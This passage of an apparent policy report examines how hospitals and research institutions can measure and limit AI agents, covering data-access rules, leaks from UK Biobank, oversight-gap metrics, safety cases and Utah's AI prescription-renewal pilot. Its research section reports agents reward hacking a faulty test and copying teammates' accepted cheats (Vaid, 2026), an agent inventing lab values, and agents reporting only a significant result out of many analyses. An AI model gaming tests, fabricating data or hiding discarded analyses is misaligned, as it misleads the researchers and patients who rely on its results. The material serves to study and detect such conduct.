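A hospital can also use the harmless test agents that check its other controls to measure how fast it would notice an incident. Once a month, at a random hour, staff could have a test agent request an invented patient's chart that it has no reason to open, then record how long someone takes to respond. Some of these drills should fall on nights and weekends. The drills measure how fast the hospital detects the kinds of acts staff thought to test, so real detection times may be longer.

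How quickly errors need to be detected depends on how much an agent does in the meantime. The expected number of wrong actions before detection is the number of tasks per day, multiplied by the share that go wrong and the number of days until someone notices. At a clinic with thirty refill requests a day, an agent would handle 1,620 requests in 54 days. If 2% led to a wrong order, as in the earlier example, about 32 wrong orders would go out before anyone noticed.

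The clinic can also use this calculation to set its limit. With such a fault, the agent sends 0.6 wrong orders a day, so if the clinic will accept no more than three on average, it has to detect the fault within five days. If the number of requests doubles, the limit falls to two and a half days.

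## Agents that handle research data and produce results

When the refill agent sends a wrong dose, a pharmacist may question it or the patient may feel unwell. Research rarely has such a last check. A participant whose data an agent misuses will probably never find out. A false finding can enter other scientists' papers, a treatment guideline or the plan for a new trial, and readers usually cannot see the analyses that failed. Institutions therefore need to measure how agents use participants' data and whether their results are reliable.

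### What the access rules require

Before a researcher can use data about people, participants normally consent to certain uses, an ethics board approves the study, and a custodian grants access for a stated purpose. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, keeps sensitive data under "controlled access", which means a committee reviews each request.

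GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the terms for using human genomic data. Researchers may use the data only for the research in their approved request, may not try to identify anyone, and must report a breach within 24 hours of identifying it. OpenAI took 29 days to give notice in the Medicare portal incident, which would have missed that deadline by four weeks. Participants' consent can restrict use further. If they did not agree to share their data with for-profit companies, those companies cannot use it, which may rule out an agent that sends data to a commercial model provider.

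NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) applies these terms to AI. Researchers may not enter controlled genomic data into public AI tools. A model they train on the data counts as a derivative, so they may share it only with other approved users and may not keep it after the project closes. In a related request for comment, NIH explains that such models may memorise and leak their training data, and describes the limits as a temporary pause.

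The notice does not mention agents, but they could break its rules more easily than chatbots. A researcher who uses a chatbot decides what to paste into it, but an agent that queries a database passes the results to its underlying model as text. If that model is a public tool, an ordinary query can break the rule even if no one types in any genotypes.

If an agent's saved notes contain participants' records, the duty to destroy data at the end of a project presumably covers the notes, but they are also the evidence of what the agent did. A log can avoid this conflict by recording each query, the code and the number of rows returned, but not the rows themselves.

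Later NIH documents do not settle these questions. In September 2025 NIH announced security standards for its repositories without mentioning agents. In December 2025 it proposed that all repositories holding controlled data review requests in advance and authenticate the requesters. Authentication shows whose account is in use, but not whether a person or an agent is operating it. The informatics association AMIA (2026) has urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments.

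In a secure research environment, researchers analyse data on the data custodian's computers and take away only results. UK LLC (2026), which runs one for British long-term health studies, does not let researchers bring pre-trained models in or take any model out, so they cannot use an agent whose language model would have to run inside the environment. OpenSAFELY, a service for analysing NHS data, requires users to be in the UK when they view aggregate results that nobody has yet checked. If an agent's model runs on a server abroad, the service would have to decide whether sending it such a result counts as access from outside the country.

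*Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, by Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, presents a way to assess the risk of releasing models trained on secure data. Like the NIH notice, it is mainly about data that might leave the environment in a model. An agent can also misuse data without removing any, for example by using it to answer a question that participants never agreed to have studied.

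### How data left two large databases

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned it that someone was offering participants' data for sale on a Chinese consumer website. The data contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought them. Its oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026), describes three listings. In two cases, people who were not registered on a project had used a registered colleague's account. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and no check established whether a "results" file contained participants' records.

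As far as the report shows, the people responsible were not using agents, but agents would make both weaknesses worse. If an agent works through a researcher's account, the custodian may be unable to distinguish the agent's actions from the researcher's. An agent told to save its output may also write a table with one row per participant, without anyone intending to export personal data. UK Biobank found that some researchers had already made a similar mistake by publishing participants' data along with their computer code.

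NIH's All of Us programme, which collects data from more than a million people in the United States, had a similar problem. *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the programme had not limited researchers' access as its own policy required. According to DHInsights, the auditors could start a forbidden download by ticking a box to confirm that they understood the rule. The inspector general recommended that NIH prevent such downloads, and closed the recommendation in April 2026 after NIH acted on it. A tick-box is an especially weak control for agents, because an agent can tick it without any researcher having read the rule.

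### Six measures for research agents

A research institution could start with the following measures.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Out-of-purpose rate | Queries outside the approved purpose ÷ queries run |
| Blocked-export rate | Exports blocked ÷ exports attempted |
| Complete-log share | Analyses with a complete log ÷ analyses run |
| Reproduction rate | Results that an independent rerun reproduces ÷ results rerun |
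| Unreported share | Analyses run but not reported ÷ analyses run |
| Error rate | Results in which checkers find an error ÷ results checked |

Software can calculate part of the **out-of-purpose rate** if the custodian turns each approval into a list of permitted variables and patient groups. Suppose an agent on a diabetes study runs 12,000 queries, and 60 request variables that are not on the list. The software would calculate a rate of 0.5%, but it would miss queries that use permitted variables to study something else, such as ancestry. If reviewers read a random 200 of the other 11,940 queries and find four like this, an estimated 239 of the 11,940 are out of purpose, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 600. The software would then have found only about a fifth of the estimated total.

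Counting known violations is a poor substitute for such a search. GAO lists 40 that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024, including seven cases of research outside the approved request. NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data in the 2023 financial year alone. It learned of the violations from researchers' reports, whistleblowers and reviews of paperwork, and did not proactively audit whether users met its security requirements. The count may therefore be low because of NIH's limited checking more than researchers' compliance.

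The **blocked-export rate** is hard to interpret alone. A rate of zero can mean that an agent never tries to export participants' data, or that the filter misses every attempt. To find out, staff can hide invented participant records in 50 test files and count how many the filter blocks. They should also count the genuine results it blocks. UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* announced a limit on file size as a first response in April. Such a limit is a crude filter, because a yes-or-no diagnosis for 500,000 people, listed in a fixed order, takes up only about 60 kilobytes, less than many charts.

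The **complete-log share** is the percentage of an agent's analyses that have a complete log. A complete log should include the version of the data, the code, the agent's model and instructions, and every result, including those the agent discarded. The total number of analyses has to come from a source the agent does not control, such as the computing platform's record of jobs. If the platform shows 400 analyses and the agent's log lists 350, of which 340 are complete, the share is 85%, not the 97% that results from using the agent's log for the total.

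### Why a false result can be reproducible

The reproduction rate shows whether the same data and code give the same answer. It detects missing files, undocumented steps and invented numbers, but a reproduced answer can still be wrong. If an agent's code selects the wrong group of patients, as Xu and colleagues warn can happen, a rerun will select the same wrong group. To find such errors, a checker has to write a new analysis from the study plan without seeing the agent's code, or test the finding in new data.

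Rerunning a reported analysis also won't reveal selective reporting. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a blood-pressure drug is linked to fewer falls, and there is actually no link. The agent tries 20 analyses, using different age groups, doses and definitions of a fall. Each has a 5% chance of appearing significant by luck. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent then reports only that the drug is linked to fewer falls in women over 75, with a p-value of 0.03. Anyone who reruns that analysis on the same data will get the same p-value, but won't see the other 19 analyses.

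The agent left out 19 of its 20 analyses, so the unreported share of 95% would reveal the problem. Analyses that use overlapping patients are not independent, so the chance of a false positive would probably be below 64%, though it cannot be below the 5% for a single test. A human researcher could do the same, but 20 analyses might take a person weeks and an agent minutes. With 200 independent analyses, at least one false positive is almost certain.

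An agent that tries many analyses and reports only a significant one can severely distort a body of research. Suppose a laboratory asks its agent 100 questions, and only ten have a real effect to find. If the agent ran one planned test per question, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it would report about eight true findings and four or five false ones. If it ran 20 independent analyses per question and reported one significant result whenever it found any, it would report about 58 false findings and at most ten true ones.

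A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of analyses. With 20 analyses, a result would be significant only if its p-value was below 0.0025, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. This works only if the analyses are counted correctly. An agent can test 20 subgroups in one script, so the institution has to count statistical comparisons, not scripts or jobs.

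Another safeguard is to keep some participants' data inaccessible to the agent and test the reported finding on those data once. A false finding would pass that test about 5% of the time, so the chance of reporting one falls from 64% to about 3%. This protection disappears if the agent may try again whenever a finding fails.

Researchers sometimes discard an analysis for a legitimate reason, such as a coding mistake or a corrupted file, and don't report it. Recording a reason for each discarded analysis, before anyone compares the results, would help reviewers distinguish these cases from misconduct.

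### Cheating that spreads between agents

Research agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, running on six commercial models, to test whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing the test, or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it wrote code to produce the answer the test expected, which its instructions forbade.

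Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw in the record that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop all later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. In another, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when the record added that auditors had later overturned the decision. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did so if it had already marked the cheat as accepted.

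The spread of cheating also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents on the second problem cheated.

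Most of the experiments used one model, Vaid usually planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages do not predict how often research agents will cheat. But a similar situation could easily arise in medical research. One agent might write a script that drops patients with unfavorable data until a result becomes significant, an automatic check might accept the script because it runs without errors, and other agents might then find it in a shared folder.

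An institution should test agents in the teams they will work in, because an agent with a low violation rate on its own may not keep it in a team. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Auditors should also sample analyses from many teams, because if bad methods spread within a team, 100 clean analyses from one team are weak evidence about other teams.

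### Where a discovery came from

Suppose a company announces that its agents searched public DNA databases and found a new enzyme system, and the company gives the agents nearly all the credit.

A university team objects that it had already found the same system and had discussed its unpublished work with the company's chatbot. The team also suspects that the company's staff guided the search more than the announcement implied.

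The company replies that it does not train its models on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read those conversations. If both statements are true, the team's work could not have reached the agents by either of those routes. But the reply does not show how much the staff guided the search. Two groups searching similar data could also have found the same thing independently.

The dispute is about provenance, the record of where a result came from. Rerunning the search could confirm that the enzyme system exists in the databases, but not who had the idea of looking there. To establish that, an outsider would need the instructions people gave the agents, the material the agents could read, and the time each promising result first appeared. Institutions could measure the share of reported discoveries that have such a record, and ask an independent person to inspect it when someone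 disputes the credit. Even a complete record would not list everything the model had learned in training, so the developer would have to provide separate evidence about that.

### Checking as the new bottleneck

Agents can produce results faster than people can check them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies validation as the new bottleneck in science.

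These are scientists' own estimates, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a lack of funds for experiments. Google and Google DeepMind, which develop research AI, also took part in the study. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise identifies validation as the new bottleneck.

Agents' results are harder to check in some fields than in others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that mathematics and theoretical computer science may speed up first, because software can check a formal proof automatically. Researchers can't use software this way to confirm that a drug prevents falls. They may need new patients and months of observation, so a medical laboratory whose agents produce ten times as many hypotheses can test only a few more of them.

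### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to describe this imbalance. They wrote about companies that use AI to develop more AI. In their terms, people have oversight of research when they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing outputs for errors. Four quantities follow from this:

- *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs.
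- *Oversight capacity* is how much the organisation could provide, given its expertise, staff and tools.
- *Oversight achieved* is how much it actually carries out.
- The *oversight gap* is demand minus the amount achieved.

Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 30 findings a month and each finding takes ten hours to check. Demand is then 300 hours a month. The staff have capacity for 200 hours, but because of deadlines they spend only 120, leaving a gap of 180 hours between demand and the checking done. Hiring another checker would raise capacity, but 80 hours already go unused, so the laboratory should first examine how deadlines keep staff from using them.

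Agents increase the demand for oversight when they produce more work or make more errors. They can increase the capacity for oversight by taking over routine tasks and leaving detailed logs, but people who no longer do the analyses themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their exported files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. Before the April incident it had no such check, so almost none of this demand was met. It then closed the platform, which removed the demand but also stopped the research. If agents doubled the number of files each researcher exported, checking by hand would take about 160 staff. UK Biobank is developing an automatic system to check exports, and its capacity to check them will depend on how many forbidden files that system catches.

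### Whether these measures suit medical research

Nobody knows exactly how many hours of checking a finding needs, although hours are a convenient unit. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking changes in the demand for checking rather than its absolute level. Of their 14 proposed metrics, the most useful for medical research is probably the share of AI-generated outputs that contain defects, reported separately for each level of human review. They would also record how serious each defect was and when someone found it.

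For example, a laboratory could randomly assign 300 of its agents' analyses to receive no review, a quick read or a full independent rerun, with 100 in each group. If auditors later found remaining errors in 12 of the unreviewed analyses, ten of those given a quick read and three of those rerun, the quick read would appear to have achieved little. Without random assignment, staff would probably send the most difficult analyses for a full rerun, and the rerun would look less effective than it is. The laboratory should also hold back the unreviewed results from publication until the audit is complete.

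Chan and colleagues also propose telling an AI system to sabotage an experiment and measuring whether anyone notices, much as a hospital can plant errors to test its reviewers. Another of their metrics is the number of real attempts to undermine research. In a medical institution, these would include an agent inventing lab values to fill a clinical trial, as one did in Li and colleagues' test.

Two differences limit how far the approach carries over to medical research. The first is how long faults take to appear. A fault in a company's software may cause a visible failure within days, while a false medical finding may go uncorrected for years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that defects in scientific papers may emerge only long after publication, and that reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect. A medical institution therefore has to pay for planned checks instead of waiting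 for defects to appear.

The other difference is that medical data come from people who agreed to particular uses. An error-free analysis can still break that agreement, and a count of defective outputs would not include the violation, so medical institutions also need the access measures.

The parties overseeing an agent also have to share information, because a data custodian sees the queries, the principal investigator sees the analyses, and a journal sees only the finished paper. A secure research environment could help by attaching a count of the statistical comparisons the agent ran on the data to each result it exports. A reviewer who read that a drug protected women over 75 would then see that the agent had made 20 comparisons to find that result.

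## Using measurements to grant, limit and withdraw authority

A hospital that has measured how often its refill agent makes mistakes, how many of them reviewers catch and how long the rest go unnoticed still has to decide what the agent may do. It needs a written scope for the agent, a limit for each metric, a rule for how much evidence is required to expand the agent's authority, and triggers for narrowing that authority or stopping the agent. The hospital should set all of these before it sees the results, because people who have already seen an error rate of 1.4% may persuade themselves that 1.5% was always acceptable.

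### Scope of practice and safety case

A nurse's scope of practice is the set of acts that a nursing licence permits. Liu and Liu's "automation scope of practice" is the equivalent for an agent. The refill agent's scope might let it send levothyroxine renewals at level A3, without approval of each case. Patients would have to be adults registered with the clinic who had a normal thyroid test in the past year, and each renewal would keep the same dose and last up to 90 days. The scope would exclude pregnant patients, because their need for the hormone changes, and would expire after a year.

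The scope defines what the agent may do, but gives no reason to think this is safe. To make that argument, Liu and Liu propose an "autonomy safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Theirs bases the agent's authority on evidence from the particular deployment and on the risks that remain. Results from another hospital are weaker evidence because its patients, laboratory reports and reviewers differ.

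Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending the action when the conditions that the argument depends on no longer hold. The refill agent could withhold a single order while the laboratory connection is down. A downgrade would move it from A3 to A2, where a clinician confirms each order. A suspension would stop the action until someone approved it again.

### A safety case for the refill agent

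The clinic might claim that, within this scope, the agent sends a wrong order in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and that staff would discover a recurring fault within five days.

Suppose clinicians have reviewed 1,250 of the agent's live orders, the first 250 before they went out and the rest within a day, and found no errors. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is then about 0.24%. Staff have also staged 50 attempts to send an order without a recent thyroid test. The software blocked them all, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. In monthly drills, staff noticed every planted fault within two days.

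Some risk remains. At ten orders a working day, or 2,500 a year, an error rate of 0.24% would mean six wrong orders a year, or twelve if the reviewers noticed only half of the errors. Other risks have no numerical estimate, such as the risk that a patient does not mention she is pregnant. The clinical owner has to accept these risks in writing.

The last part of the safety case lists the stopping conditions.

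| Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory connection fails | Withhold the order and pass the case to a nurse | Software |
| The vendor changes the model | Downgrade to A2 until the agent passes the clinic's test cases again | IT security |
| Weekly errors exceed the control chart's upper limit | Downgrade to A2 during the investigation | Clinical owner |
| Nobody reviews the weekly sample | Downgrade to A2 | Clinical owner |
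| One order goes out without a recent thyroid test | Suspend sending | Clinical owner |
| One order goes to the wrong patient | Suspend all the agent's work | Any clinician |

Under the fourth trigger, a missing measurement counts as a failed one. Without this trigger, a clinic could keep its agent at A3 by no longer looking for errors.

The people who write a safety case usually want the agent approved, so the hospital should ask someone else to look for flaws in the case. The method is also unproven. Liu and Liu use their examples to illustrate how to classify actions and do not claim that the examples establish safety. They want independent studies of the method's burden and its effects on care.

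### The American Medical Association's framework

The AMA released a governance framework for clinical agents in October 2026. According to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), its principle is that agents need supporting evidence before they perform clinical functions, and that their performance must stay high. The framework includes four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce says the questions are meant to guide decisions about liability and licensing.

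The refill agent's scope of practice would answer the questions about tasks and situations. The AMA already had a policy on accountability, which Tyroch (2026) reproduces in the resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*. Under that policy, developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for the systems' failures, and a physician's judgment should enter earlier in the care plan as the potential for harm grows.

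Two hospitals could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether 250 reviewed orders are enough evidence, a question Utah has had to decide for real patients.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title, sets the terms of Doctronic's pilot. Doctronic's AI may renew existing prescriptions for any of 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment. Patients prove their identity and photograph the medicine's label. The system checks the label against a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. Complex cases go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

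The agreement sets out three phases of review by physicians.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, which needs such monitoring, and chlorthalidone, for which the memorandum itself would require a blood test. The office relied on the monitoring exclusion when it decided against making access to patients' health records compulsory. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note the reasons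 when they decline.

The same memorandum proposed narrowing the agent's scope. The agent would no longer handle refills of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots, Doctronic would have to ask patients about bleeding and refer any "yes" to a physician. Public warnings from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards prompted these changes before any metric had crossed a limit. A hospital should also allow warnings like these to trigger changes in an agent's scope.

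There is little evidence so far. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The report also summarises Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the AI's disagreements with its supervising clinicians as minor to moderate risk at most. In July, according to Perrone, physicians were still reviewing every refill and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

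Nonalgorithmic reports that the company claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But in 13 of the reviewed renewals, there were safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Those 13 cases are 0.6% of the total if the reviewers examined all 2,317 requests made by the end of September, and more than 2% if they examined only the fewer than 600 that the AI completed.

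### What 250 reviews can show

If physicians check 250 renewals and find no error, the rule of three (three divided by the number checked) gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate. After 1,250 without an error, the limit falls to 0.24%. The pilot's reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI, so its limits are higher. At 97% agreement, reviewers would disagree with about eight of the first 250 decisions, and the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. These figures also don't come from blind review, so automation bias may have raised the agreement.

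The 1.2% is also an average over very different drugs. The list sorts its medicines into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If 250 error-free reviews were spread evenly among them, each class would have about 28, and its upper limit would be about 10%. Nonalgorithmic describes a design that has 250 reviews for each group of medicines, which is stricter than the signed agreement. That would lower the limit to 1.2% for every group, but a group that accounts for 2% of requests would need about four years to reach 250 reviews at the pilot's pace.

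Accounts of the second phase also differ. The agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. Both may be accurate, because the state can amend the agreement in writing. But a 10% sample would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. If the reviews found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would then be 3% instead of 0.3%.

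The third phase is weaker still, because at fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, a sample of 5–10% is at most three to seven cases. Sampling a fixed number each month, such as 50, or all renewals if there are fewer, would protect patients better while volumes are low.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic uses how often the AI agrees with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah does require Legion, a service that renews psychiatric medicines, to reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 97% would be below the first threshold if both companies count agreement the same way.

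### Objections from physicians

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which urged immediate suspension. They worried mainly that the AI would come to authorise refills without adequate clinical oversight. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, has said that patients' circumstances often change within six months, so an earlier prescription may no longer be appropriate.

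The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every refill, and that officials could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. The first argument is sound for phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what would happen after that phase. The second argument would be more reassuring if the benchmarks were numerical.

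National bodies have objected too. Tyroch's resolution, proposed to the AMA's section for private practice, cites Doctronic and calls for model legislation against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe. In June the AMA's delegates took a milder position, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), asking for auditable data on safety and efficacy and a study of how to license autonomous AI.

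Utah has meanwhile widened its programme. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that an AI system may now issue first-time acne prescriptions, with doctors reviewing every case. Starting the new task under full review is sensible, because success at renewing prescriptions is weak evidence that an AI system can choose a treatment. The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

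### Zero, human error or expected harm

Even with perfect data, people can disagree about the limit because they compare the agent with different things. Suppose a clinic's agent handles 1,000 prescription renewals and sends ten wrong orders, four of which harm a patient because the agent overlooked abnormal blood tests. Staff sent 20 wrong orders in the previous 1,000 renewals. Most had the wrong quantity, and only one did harm. But staff were slow, so 50 patients ran out of medicine, and two of them were harmed.

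| Comparison | Limit | Agent's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No wrong orders | 10 | Fails |
| Human error rate | 20 wrong orders | 10 | Passes |
| Expected harm | 3 patients harmed | 4 | Fails |

The agent would have passed the test of expected harm if staff had been slower. If 100 patients had run out of medicine and four of them had been harmed, the total harmed without the agent would have been five. Comparing expected harm comes closest to what patients care about, but it is also the hardest comparison to make, because a difference between three and four harmed patients could easily be chance. The clinic would need many thousands of renewals to be sure.

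Utah's policy office prefers to compare the AI with actual practice. In its memorandum, the office points out that clinicians covering for colleagues often approve refills with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. It argues that requiring access to health records would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill do not meet. The office acknowledges that this argument has weaknesses, since a pharmacist can talk to the patient and missing test results matter most in long-term illness. It also concedes that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, so the human standard has not yet been quantified.

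A limit of zero is suitable for actions that software can block, but human prescribers would also fail if it applied to every kind of error. For other errors, a clinic can require the agent to do at least as well as the clinic's staff did on similar cases. It can then compare the harm caused by the agent's mistakes and the staff's, since an agent can make fewer mistakes but more serious ones.

The choice of limit should not rest with anyone who gains from a particular answer. A vendor will probably favour a limit based on expected benefit, which it would estimate itself, while a profession whose work is at stake may favour a limit of zero. The clinical owner could propose the limit, and the AI committee, with a pharmacist and a patient representative among its members, could decide.

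### Gaming at the margin

A pass mark encourages companies to game the measurement, as Goodhart's law predicts. Under Legion's first requirement, four disagreements in 250 pass and five fail, so a company with five could pass by reclassifying one borderline case. Independent reviewers who don't know the running total would have no reason to do that.

Retaking the test makes it easier for a weak agent to pass. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of passing on 250 cases. If the company can make a small change and start again, the agent has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The second requirement, on 1,000 further cases, would almost certainly catch such an agent, but those cases are reviewed only after the prescription has gone out. The state should therefore record every attempt and require a larger sample after a failure.

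A company can also raise its agreement rate by having the agent refuse or hand over every difficult request. Patients are safer as a result, but fewer of them benefit. Utah requires Doctronic to report each month the number of refusals and how often physicians agreed with the refusals, which helps reveal this practice.

Each decision to expand an agent's authority carries less risk if the steps are small. A clinic could let the agent send five orders a day on its own, then ten, then twenty, so that few patients are put at risk if it passed a test by luck. A threshold is still useful, because without one the decision to expand authority is open to the same pressures, and outsiders cannot see when someone has bent the rules.

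### When stopping an agent harms patients

Withdrawing an agent also carries risk. The Utah memorandum cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and reports that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Some of these adults may have no quick alternative if the service closes suddenly. This is a good reason to prefer a downgrade to a shutdown where a downgrade would remove the danger, but it does not justify leaving a dangerous agent in place.

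Downgrading an agent requires staff to take on more of the work. If a clinic's agent handles thirty requests a day and a clinician spends four minutes on each, A2 takes two hours of her time every day. A clinic that cut those two hours when it introduced the agent will struggle to suspend it, even if its measurements are poor. The safety case should therefore name who would take over the work. Staff can deal first with patients who have the fewest tablets left, and in Utah a pharmacist's emergency refill can cover up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed.

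The clinic can test this plan as it tests its other controls. Once or twice a year, it could switch the agent to A2 for a week when no fault has occurred, then record how long patients waited and how many ran out of medicine. The clinic could also use those figures to weigh the measured effects of withdrawal against the harm from the agent's errors.

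## What rules require and what institutions measure

Few rules that apply to hospitals' agents set a pass mark like the one Utah gave Legion. Most of the numbers in these rules are periods of time, such as how long to keep a log or how soon to report a breach, and almost none measures how well people oversee an agent. Surveys report how many hospitals test their predictive models but contain very little about how hospitals check agents.

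### HIPAA's access and audit controls

HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to assign a unique identifier to each user of a system that holds electronic patient data, to record and examine activity in that system, and to review the records regularly. It does not define "regularly" or specify how much of the activity someone must examine, so its wording fits both a hospital that investigates every unusual access and one that samples a few records each quarter.

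The rule predates AI agents and does not mention them. If the refill agent logs in under a clinician's identifier, the audit log will record the agent's actions as the clinician's. A separate identifier for each agent avoids this and lets the hospital count the agent's tool calls.

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard is the legal counterpart of the PHI minimisation indicator. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the data it uses, and must decide which roles need which kinds of data. But the standard doesn't set a percentage of workflows that must comply.

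HIPAA requires hospitals to tell patients about a breach within 60 days of discovering it, or of when they would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. It sets no fixed time limit for detection. If a hospital took 54 days to notice an agent's unauthorised access, as OpenAI may have done in the Medicare case, and then used the full 60 days, patients would learn of the access 114 days after it happened.

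The Security Rule has long called for procedures for revoking access, but it sets no deadline. In January 2025 the US health department proposed that hospitals end a departing worker's access within one hour. The proposal would have covered the physician in the Ontario case had he worked in the United States, but its deadline applied to people, not to retired AI agents.

### Which agents the FDA regulates

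The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which broadly means software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress has excluded administrative software from that definition, along with some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To be excluded, decision-support software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations.

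The FDA therefore does not normally regulate an agent that books appointments or prepares bills. It might not regulate a refill agent that drafts orders for a physician either. The case for excluding a refill agent that sends orders without approval is weaker, because no clinician reviews the orders before they take effect. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper does not settle such cases. Covington notes that the agency expects some agentic systems to count as devices and others not to, and that it has not proposed a separate framework for them.

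The law also requires periodic reports on the benefits and risks of the excluded software. The FDA asked for input on the next one in 2026, and the American Hospital Association was among those that responded (AHA, 2026). These reports could provide evidence on agents that the FDA does not review.

The existing rules for software that counts as a medical device are largely reporting deadlines. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. A hospital has ten working days to report a death. The FDA can also attach conditions to an authorisation and order manufacturers to study certain higher-risk devices after sale. None of this requires hospitals to routinely measure an agent's error rate or the share of its errors that reviewers catch.

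The quality rules for manufacturers require new verification after a design change, but as Lenz points out, the performance of generative AI can drift even when the design stays the same. A fault that appears because the patient population has changed would not trigger the requirement.

These rules have been tested on few products. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's clearance in December 2025, unless MedTech Dive excludes products that follow a fixed treatment protocol.

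### The August 2026 discussion paper

The discussion paper sets no requirements, and the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The agency has left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring after sale might need new powers, while those for testing before sale fit existing processes.

Three of the monitoring ideas resemble measures that a hospital could use itself: repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of cases, and watching for drift. The FDA has not specified how often to repeat the tests, how many cases to review or how much decline to tolerate. It has asked for advice on endpoints and sample sizes for clinical studies, and on how device makers can detect and respond to updates to a model that another company supplies. This last question is the manufacturer's version of the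 control drift problem.

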